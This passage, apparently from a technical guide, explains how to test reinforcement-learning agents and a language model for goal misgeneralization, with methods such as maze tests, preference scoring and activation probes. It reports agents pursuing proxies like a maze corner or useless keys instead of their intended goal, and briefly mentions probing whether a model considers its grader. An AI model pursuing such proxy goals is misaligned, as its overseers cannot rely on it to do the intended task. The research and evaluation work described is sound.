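Selecting the mazes with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret failed. In the corner environment, around 80% of the selected mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. No agent can score in such a maze, so training on it teaches nothing. The agents trained this way didn't become competent at the ordinary mazes. A maze with unreachable cheese has zero regret, because the best possible score is also zero.

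To check that low scores meant proxy pursuit, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the trained agents with a reward for the proxy, which they had never used in training. Agents that scored low on the cheese scored high on the corner or the dish, and proxy scores fell as cheese scores rose. In the keys environment, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test mazes had only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had more than it could use.

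### When the test removes competence

The second scoring matters because an agent can score low on the intended goal without pursuing the proxy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study on goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to cross a grid with the goal always in the top-right corner and the lava always in the same place. The agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava, which shows that it hadn't learned to reach the goal in general. This doesn't show that it was pursuing the corner, because an agent pursuing the corner should still have got there.

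The training setup makes a capability failure likely, since an agent that always sees the same layout can succeed by memorizing a route. A better test would first train the agent on many layouts, then change the lava but leave the goal in the corner to check that the agent can still find its way. Moving the goal would reveal little about what the agent was pursuing unless it had passed that check first.

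For the mouse, the equivalent check uses unfamiliar mazes with the cheese still in the corner. If the mouse solves these, it can navigate new layouts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this kind of check, and nearly all of their agents did well. The exception was the keys-and-chests agent trained only on mazes with many keys. It did poorly when keys were scarce, so its behaviour in those mazes would be weak evidence about its goal.

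The test mazes also need a check that the mouse can still navigate, because it may manage the ordinary mazes and fail only when the cheese moves. Two ways to check are to score the mouse on the proxy goal and to compare the length of its runs with those of an agent that moves at random. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, a random agent took 96 steps on average, while a trained agent took 4.

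Recording runs in which the agent reaches neither object also helps. Brown and Young tested each pair of objects 100 times and counted "neither" as a separate outcome when the agent reached no object within 200 steps. Suppose an agent reaches the gem 9 times, the line once and neither object 90 times. It chooses the gem in 90% of the runs in which it reaches an object, but in most runs it reaches neither.

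### When the test introduces an unfamiliar object

An agent can also lose competence because it has never seen the test object. An agent that learned to find a yellow line using the red and green grids never needed the blue grid. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered such agents a blue line and a yellow gem, some of them lost much of their ability to reach either object. Changing the number of familiar objects can have a similar effect. One agent trained on a single white line became much less capable when the maze contained two.

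Other agents may have avoided the new object. After training to reach a red line on a black background, some agents chose red over blue or green in more than 80% of runs. Even an agent that always preferred red should choose it less often than that, because it would sometimes step on the other object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls. A tester who saw only the percentage would conclude that the agents were especially attracted to red.

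The tester should test each object alone before making the agent choose between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this for the yellow line by pairing it with a black gem, which was invisible against the black background. If an agent can't reach an object when there is nothing else to pursue, then ignoring it in a two-object maze isn't evidence that the agent prefers the other one. The tester should also look at the image at the resolution the agent receives, and run some mazes with no visible object, because an agent can reach an object without seeing it. A few of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents found invisible objects in 38 steps on average, much faster than random movement, so they must have had some way of searching.

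### When the proxy has no clear meaning

A test can also fail because pursuing the proxy would not lead to any particular behaviour. In the corner environment, each square of a test maze, including the corner, has a 25% chance of being a wall, so a corner-seeking mouse has no corner to reach in roughly a quarter of the test mazes. It might stop nearby, wander, or come across the cheese on the way. By the formal definition, every policy is equally good at the proxy in these mazes, so they can still count as distinguishing and be useful for training, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the mouse is pursuing the corner.

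A program can find unsuitable mazes before the test by computing the shortest routes from the mouse to the cheese and to the corner. The tester can then drop any maze where either route is missing or the two routes never diverge. If unsolvable mazes stay in, the highest achievable score will be below 1, so the tester needs a benchmark. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the agents trained only on distinguishing mazes as their benchmark.

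Sometimes the proxy is vague even when the agent can reach everything. "Collect keys" doesn't specify how far out of its way the agent should go for a key when a chest is nearby. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest quantifying the proxy, for example with a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing this proxy should make long detours for spare keys when $\eta$ is close to 0 and behave almost as intended when $\eta$ is close to 1. Fixing $\eta$ before the test makes the prediction falsifiable, because a value chosen afterwards can be made to fit nearly any amount of key-collecting.

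## Scoring the agent's choices

After recording the agent's runs in mazes where the cheese and the corner are in different places, a tester has to infer which goal the agent pursues. The first step is to check that a mouse that missed the cheese didn't just get lost.

### Ruling out a capability failure

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent is capable of the intended task in the test setting but does some other task well instead. They provisionally define a model as *capable* of a task in a given setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be brief extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt.

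One test of a sphere-visiting agent shows how the criterion works. When the agent followed an "anti-expert", a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it could clearly still navigate, and its observations included the penalties that showed the order was wrong. It did well at the task of following its partner.

When the agent got stuck under a flipped view, a little extra training might have taught it to cope. The failure still wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization, because the agent wasn't doing any other task well.

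To apply the criterion to the mouse, a tester could copy the network, train the copy briefly with the cheese in random places, and compare its progress with a new network's. If the copy learns much faster, the original was capable of reaching the cheese. But a mouse might recognize cheese only in the top-right corner. If its copy needed almost as much training as a new network, the original's failure would count as a capability failure under the criterion, even though the mouse walks to the corner competently.

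Shah and colleagues don't specify how much tuning is too much. For their own examples, they use a looser standard that requires the model to visibly keep clear capabilities and score close to the optimum on some non-trivial task.

The mean run length can make an agent's competence hard to judge. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could solve more than half of its mazes in about 4 steps, get stuck in the rest, and average 200 steps per run. Its mean would be worse than the 96 steps of an agent moving at random, but its median would be 4. They rarely saw this happen, but it is easy to check for.

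### Comparing a goal with a habit

An agent can also look competent without pursuing a goal, as a mouse with the "up and right" habit would in many mazes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. We can describe the system as a *device*, by listing which output follows each input, or as an *agent*, by naming a goal and assuming that the system mostly acts to achieve it.

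The laws of physics predict more about a falling stone than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. Describing a Go-playing network as a device takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization formally. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes in a test, $R$ a possible goal written as a reward function, and $d$ a possible device. $P(R)$ and $P(d)$ are the weights the observer gives them in advance. The probability of the path under each kind of description is then

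$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} P(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} P(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d).$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the test and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The observer can then use $P(R\mid\tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,P(R)$ to infer which goals are likely.

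The calculation of $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ assumes that the agent takes a best move for $R$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another move otherwise, and averages over every error rate $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a mouse makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the corner. Under the goal "corner", the path has probability $\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon = 1/11$. A mouse choosing among four moves at random would take the same path with probability $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million.

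Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals they considered were all the accessible squares, plus the square that held the real goal in each run. Their devices could detect only the type of square in the direction of the last move. With equal weight on agents and devices, the probability that a path comes from an agent is $p_{\text{agt}}/(p_{\text{agt}}+p_{\text{dev}})$.

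| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent", as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old place is the case of goal misgeneralization. The agent description makes this path $e^{30-14.1} = e^{15.9}$, or about 8 million, times as probable as the device description does, so the probability of "agent" is above 0.9999. The path to the new place also favours "agent", so this probability alone doesn't show whether the agent has the right goal. The test reward distinguishes the two paths because it is low only for the path to the old place.

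The random steps imitate a policy that has memorized one route and fails when it leaves that route. The device description does better here, and the figures 72 and 69 give $1/(1+e^{72-69}) \approx 0.047$. The published value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 instead of 3, and rounding in 72 and 69 could explain the gap.

Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths to match each description rather than taking them from trained networks, so the results show that the formula can separate textbook cases. Using it on a real agent is harder. They say a useful set of weights over goals is generally hard to define and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which attempts a related method in more complex environments, notes that Orseau and colleagues tested theirs only in small gridworlds.

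The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. A device that detects only the square ahead can't produce many routes through a maze, which favours the agent description. If the observer allows any computer program as a device, some program can compute the best moves for a given goal, so Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device then adds only a limited amount of complexity. Calling a system an "agent" therefore means that a goal describes it better than the alternatives a particular observer considered.

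### One goal or several

Langosco and colleagues' calculation assumes a single goal for the whole path. Orseau and colleagues also allow the goal to change, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, and a system that changes goals rarely can still count as an agent. Scoring the maze mouse requires a similar allowance, because its apparent goal varies from maze to maze.

Mini and colleagues ran one of the original maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those runs.

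The description "It seeks the corner, not the cheese" therefore fits at most 28.6% of this agent's runs, and probably fewer, because in some mazes the mouse reached neither place. It fits some related networks better: those trained with the cheese always in the corner square, or in the top-right 2-by-2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict which runs would end at the cheese. They used logistic regression, which fits an equation for the odds of an outcome. If $p$ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, their main equation has the form

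$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3,$$

where $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three fitted coefficients were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger and the others stayed the same.

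The equation correctly predicted 82.4% of the runs held back from the fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so the three features removed more than a third of the errors. This is good evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't show how much of the choice is still unexplained. The policy picks its moves partly at random and ran once in each maze, so the errors in the other 17.6% of runs could reflect missing features or chance. Repeated runs in the same mazes would help to separate the two.

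### Whether the three features are real

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two features is 0.886. When features are this closely related, a problem called *multicollinearity*, it is hard to tell from a regression which one matters, and a coefficient may even have the wrong sign.

In a forum post on the same analysis, Peli Grietzer measured the problem with variance inflation factors, where a value above 4 is a warning. The factor was 1.05 for the distance from cheese to corner, but 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances from the decision square. The researchers ran several checks:

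- They fitted all six distances that were predictive on their own, using 2,000 random divisions of the data. Only the three chosen features kept the same sign throughout.
- They fitted 200 random subsets of the features. The two distances from the decision square never changed sign. The forum post mentions a few changes for the distance from cheese to corner, while the later paper reports none.
- They repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs. Most results held, but the straight-line distance from the decision square no longer improved the predictions at all.

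The researchers also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walking route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed. This reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. The edits are stronger evidence than the regression because they change one feature at a time, and because the outcome is the mouse's first move at the decision square. The regression uses whether the mouse ever reached the cheese, and a long route gives it more chances to go wrong even if it set out for the cheese.

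The evidence is therefore strongest for the number of steps and weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square. Grietzer says the statistics are not fully rigorous.

The weakest of the three features, straight-line distance, matters for whether the mouse has one goal or several. If an agent gave the cheese one fixed value and the corner another, and discounted both for delay, its choices would depend on the number of steps to each, with no reason to depend on the straight-line distance through walls. If the effect of straight-line distance is real, this simple account is wrong. Grietzer prefers to think of the policy as several learned tendencies whose influence depends on the situation, but also suggests a single goal that might fit. The mouse could gain value on every turn from being near the corner, gain a constant amount from being on the cheese, discount the future,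 and not take into account that reaching the cheese ends the run. A fair way to compare these accounts would be to test how well each predicts behaviour in new mazes.

### Does the pattern need unusual training?

A commenter on the post objected that the pattern appears only under a narrow and artificial condition, when an agent often misses the cheese. The commenter expected a small change in training, such as using 25 positions scattered around the maze instead of the 25 squares in one corner, to produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese.

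One of the researchers replied that similar behaviour had appeared in networks trained with other region sizes and in some that a colleague had retrained. Even the network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 by 15 squares sometimes went to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues later fitted the same three features to 13 networks, trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each network. The coefficients for the number of steps and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

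So the pattern isn't peculiar to one network. But all 13 trained with the cheese in the same part of the maze, and the reply conceded that scattering the 25 positions might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results support this, since their agents learned to seek the cheese once it could be anywhere in enough of the training mazes. Different training could remove the pattern, as the objection claims, but that doesn't change how this agent behaves, and a tester given a trained agent can't assume that its training was varied enough.

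### Scoring many goals at once

Brown and Young studied many more agents and objects, in 8-by-8 mazes. They first trained twelve agents on a single object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made copies of each agent and trained each copy further on one of eight red or black objects, which gave another 96 agents. The main analysis uses these 108 agents. They trained another 190 with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

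To score the 24 objects from each agent's choices in the 276 pairings, Brown and Young used the Elo system that ranks chess players. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of objects A and B, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

If object A scores 200 points higher than the other object, the agent picks A about 76% of the time. With a 400-point lead, it picks A about 91% of the time. The outcome "neither object" has a fixed score of zero, so the agent usually fails to reach or doesn't pursue an object with a negative score.

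The model has to fit 276 pairings with 24 scores, so it can fit only some patterns of choice. If an agent chooses A over B by 4 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that it will choose A over C by 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time. An agent that preferred C to A would contradict the model.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairings and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairings, excluding those where the rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, even for objects they had never trained on.

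Consistent average preferences don't rule out the kind of switching that Mini and colleagues found. Each pairing combines 100 runs in different mazes, with the objects at different distances. An agent that went to the nearer object unless the farther one was red could still produce an orderly set of scores. The scores predict how often it chooses red objects over many mazes, but they wouldn't show the rule it follows in any one maze.

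Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all the agents, the features used as training goals had strengths of 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The colour of a red or blue diamond therefore counted for more than its shape.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this wasn't a general preference for such objects, the researchers compared agents whose training differed only in the feature being tested. When the two training goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more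 during the second stage, but valued the cross shape much less than it otherwise would have.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It simulates training by tracking a list $w$ of ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights of a real network. An object's features are a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, and its value to the agent is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.

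The simulation repeatedly changes $w$ in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. A term with weight $\kappa$ keeps it from becoming completely reliable, so the value of the goal settles at $1/\kappa$. If training starts from $w_0$ with no other object in the maze, it ends close to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\kappa - \phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi.$$

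The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and its final value. The agent learns less as this gap shrinks. The fitted $\kappa$ was 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43. As a simplified example, suppose all values start at zero, the agent learns every feature equally fast, and features don't affect each other.

| Feature | Value after a red cross only | Value after a red diamond, then a red cross |
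|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.72 |

Training on the red diamond splits a value of 1.43 equally between "red" and "diamond". A red cross is then already worth 0.72, so the second stage adds only the remaining 0.72, split equally between "red" and "cross". Red becomes stronger, the cross gets half its usual value, and the diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Brown and Young observed these effects in real agents.

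The method's score is its average error in predicting each agent's choices from its training, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing all outcomes equally and 0.204 for a version that used only the final training goal. Fitting separate scores to each agent reduced the error to 0.092, but that requires testing the agent first. A version that used all the training goals but left out their order did almost as well as the full method, at 0.153. Including an agent's earlier goals therefore improves the predictions a lot, but including their order adds little on average.

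The method has been shown to work for only one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The preference for shape may well be specific to convolutional networks, the image-processing networks that Brown and Young used, since earlier studies found the same bias in them.

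With only one random seed per training procedure, the study could also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Only one both stayed highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 turns out this way, a sample of 100 has about an 18% chance of containing one.

### What to report

A test report should give the rates at which the agent chose each target and reached neither, broken down by condition, because an average can hide which conditions the agent fails in. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" An overall success rate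 would have hidden the fact that the model asked at least one question before answering.

The rates also need a baseline, such as how often the agent reaches an invisible target by accident. When the goal is a matter of degree, reference agents are a useful baseline. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It had trained only on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around. Once the monsters were gone in runs of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields, while an agent trained on the longer runs collected them at about the rate of a random agent. The comparison shows that the first agent valued shields too much, though it still collected some apples.

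Uncertainty depends first on the number of runs. When Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, the 95% confidence interval was roughly 82% to 94%. They also tested whether their CoinRun agent was seeking the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, but the true rate of stopping there could still be as high as about 2.6%.

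After training with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, the maze network reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs where the cheese was outside that region and off the route to the corner. It did so more often when the cheese was near the corner and a short walk from the decision square. The 95% interval, about 70% to 73%, reflects only the random choice of mazes for this one network. Estimating how another network from the same training would behave requires training several with different seeds and reporting how much their results vary.

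## Reading goal information from the network's activations

When the mouse walks past the cheese, its behaviour doesn't show whether the network detected the cheese at all. To help find out, researchers can look at the network's activations directly or train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact about the situation from the activations alone.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the mouse's network registers which half of the maze the cheese is in. The procedure has five steps:

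1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run the network on many mazes and save its activations at that layer.
3. Label each saved set "left" or "right", depending on where the cheese was.
4. Fit the probe to some of the labelled examples, leaving the network itself unchanged.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on mazes that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest probe is linear. If $z$ is the list of activations, it gives the probability of "right" as

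$$p = \sigma(w\cdot z + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the "right" examples and low for the others. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

The fifth step is essential because a layer usually has far more activations than the researcher has examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained 148 linear probes, each to detect one kind of object, such as dogs or cars, from the activations of an image-recognition network. Each probe was trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 classified their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

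Good accuracy on new inputs still doesn't show what a probe is reading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that their horse probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to pick out those images. Its training data contained no horses, so it could learn only features that tend to appear with them. They did the same for every kind of object. On the original task, these deliberately wrong probes averaged 74%, only 7 points below the ordinary ones. The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, which suggests that the ordinary probes relied heavily on the same correlated features.

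For the mouse, the obvious correlated feature is the top-right corner of the maze. The mazes vary in size within a fixed frame, so this corner appears at different places in the picture, and in training the cheese moves with it. A probe trained on these mazes to locate the cheese might be locating the corner instead, and testing it on more mazes of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The researcher has to test it on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and preferably train it on such mazes too. If the cheese is at the bottom left and the probe still gives its location as the top right, the probe is detecting the corner.

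One way to probe for the goal is to label each maze with the place the mouse later went. Mini and colleagues predicted 82.4% of these outcomes from three distances in the maze, without looking inside the network. A probe could match that figure by reading the same distances from the activations, even if nothing in the network represented a choice between goals. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting whether a language model saw test questions in training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of inputs. By this standard, a probe that predicted the mouse's destination 83% of the time would provide almost no new information. A probe for whether a language model is considering its grader needs the same comparison, because prompts that mention grading also differ from other prompts in wording.

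### Is the probe doing the work?

A large probe can work out an answer that the network never computed. The mouse's input is a picture that shows the cheese, so a large enough probe could find the cheese from any layer that preserves the picture, just as it could from the picture itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word in a sentence. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

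| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well on labels with no linguistic meaning. Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer seems more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

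As a control for the mouse, the researcher could pick a random half of the maze's squares and train the same probe to predict whether the cheese is on one of them. If the probe learned this as easily as "left or right", its accuracy on "left or right" would not be evidence that the network represents the two halves of the maze as such. But the probe can only learn the random half by using information about the cheese's position, so low selectivity wouldn't mean that the activations lack this information.

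Later work accepted the need for a baseline but disputed the control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the task is unnatural and rewards pure memorization, because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. They find that this measure is stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy is not.

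Another control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on the activations of a language network with random weights could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about reviews, but its activations still depended on the words in them. The paper's title refers to a similar result, in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomized network as well, and judging the trained network's result by how far it exceeds the randomized one's.

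A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes that predicted chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from the activations of a network trained to design drugs. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. For every property, the two scores were within 0.036 of each other.

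A probe could probably also find the cheese's location in an untrained copy of the mouse's network, because the network's layers process the picture region by region and so keep a rough record of what was where. If so, a successful probe for the cheese would show little about what training had done. The trained network might still use the cheese's location, though, since a network can use information it didn't have to learn to extract.

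A failed probe is weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* points out that a linear probe's failure shows only that a linear probe can't find the property at the chosen place in the network. The information may be in another layer or in a form that the probe can't detect.

### The channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues located the cheese information in the mouse's network by looking at the activations, without a probe. They chose a layer with 128 channels, about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. Each number depends mainly on one region of the picture, so plotting a channel gives a coarse map of the maze.

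Mini and colleagues had built an editor that let them move the cheese and watch the channels change. One of them, Peli Grietzer, looked through the channels that responded to the presence of cheese and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team inspected the remaining channels by eye and judged that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, with channel 55 as their main example.

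Judging by eye avoids a risk of using a probe, which is a second model that could compute the answer itself. But it has no fixed threshold, so another team might have counted 9 channels or 15. It also can't show that a channel carries only the cheese's position. The researchers suspected that the negative values in channel 55 were mostly noise. They couldn't determine this by looking at the channel, because the next block of the network starts by setting negative values to zero, but a second path around that step passes them on.

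Channel 55 also tracks cheese outside the region where the cheese was placed during training. When this mouse passes the cheese on its way to the corner, its network has therefore probably detected it, although later layers might still lose the information or give it little weight.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it?

The forum post that first presented these results described such channels as parts of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as motivation when it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should change this belief, and that channel 55 does change when the cheese moves.

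One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, a signal for the cheese's location is one component of the motivation. The researcher added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation, so anyone who finds one will naturally wonder whether it is "just noting where the cheese is".

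A second reply was that several of the channels encode the cheese's location but seemed to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. A single all-purpose record of the cheese's position would not explain these differences, so the team could think of each channel as a gate to its own cheese-seeking computation. Mini and colleagues concede in the post that they don't yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

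The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that changing an agent's beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond unpredictably to a changed belief. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts of the network, if any exist, that allow reliable control. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs has limits, and said the main aim was to understand how learned motivations are structured.

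This dispute is partly about words, but the objection is right that the channel alone does not show that the mouse seeks cheese. A mouse that avoided cheese would have just as much need to know where it was. A corner-seeking mouse could also use the cheese as a landmark, because in training the cheese was always near the corner. Suppose that 90% of corner-seeking networks and all cheese-seeking ones would develop a channel like this. Finding it would then favour "cheese" over "corner" by only 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single choice at a decision square. The reply's definition also requires that the signal attract the agent, and the researchers had to edit the channels and watch where the mouse went to establish that.

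### A language model that finds its way through a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model received a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It chose one move at a time and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to dense mazes.

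The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. So, unlike the mouse, the model showed no sign of preferring one corner.

Keys affected the model's behaviour more. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in every run. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In another set, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed a useless key. Across all runs in this set, the model collected the key in 67.3% and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% reaching the goal in matching grids without a key.

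The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the prompt's advice too readily. The prompt described how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. The results also lack a baseline for how often the model takes the same route or crosses the same square by chance, when there is no key there.

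#### Decoding a map

To find out what information about each grid the model had encoded, the researchers saved its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map.

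A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe rarely missed the goal's square, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less accurately. The decoded map therefore shows the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

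The researchers take the linear probe's failure as a sign that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form. However, the linear probe had a handicap. For a square at $(x, y)$, it computed a score for "goal" of the form

$$s(x,y) = w\cdot z + c_1 x + c_2 y + b.$$

The activations $z$ add the same amount, $w\cdot z$, to the "goal" score of every square in a grid, so they can't single one out. A probe of this form would struggle to locate the goal even if the activations held its coordinates in the simplest linear form. A fairer test would have a linear probe predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone. A linear probe predicted the number of steps to the goal nearly as well as a nonlinear one, with average errors of 3.4 and 3.2 steps before reasoning.

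The nonlinear probe had 1,024 hidden units, about as many as the probe that was barely selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. The study reports no map-probe results for random control labels or an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 70% reflects what the model learned and how much comes from the probe's own training.

#### Comparing the moves with the map

A decoded map can help show whether a mistake came from a wrong belief. If the model moves away from the goal but towards the goal's location on the decoded map, it may be pursuing the right goal with poor information. The researchers worked out the shortest routes on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves followed one. Of the model's mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal moves on the decoded map.

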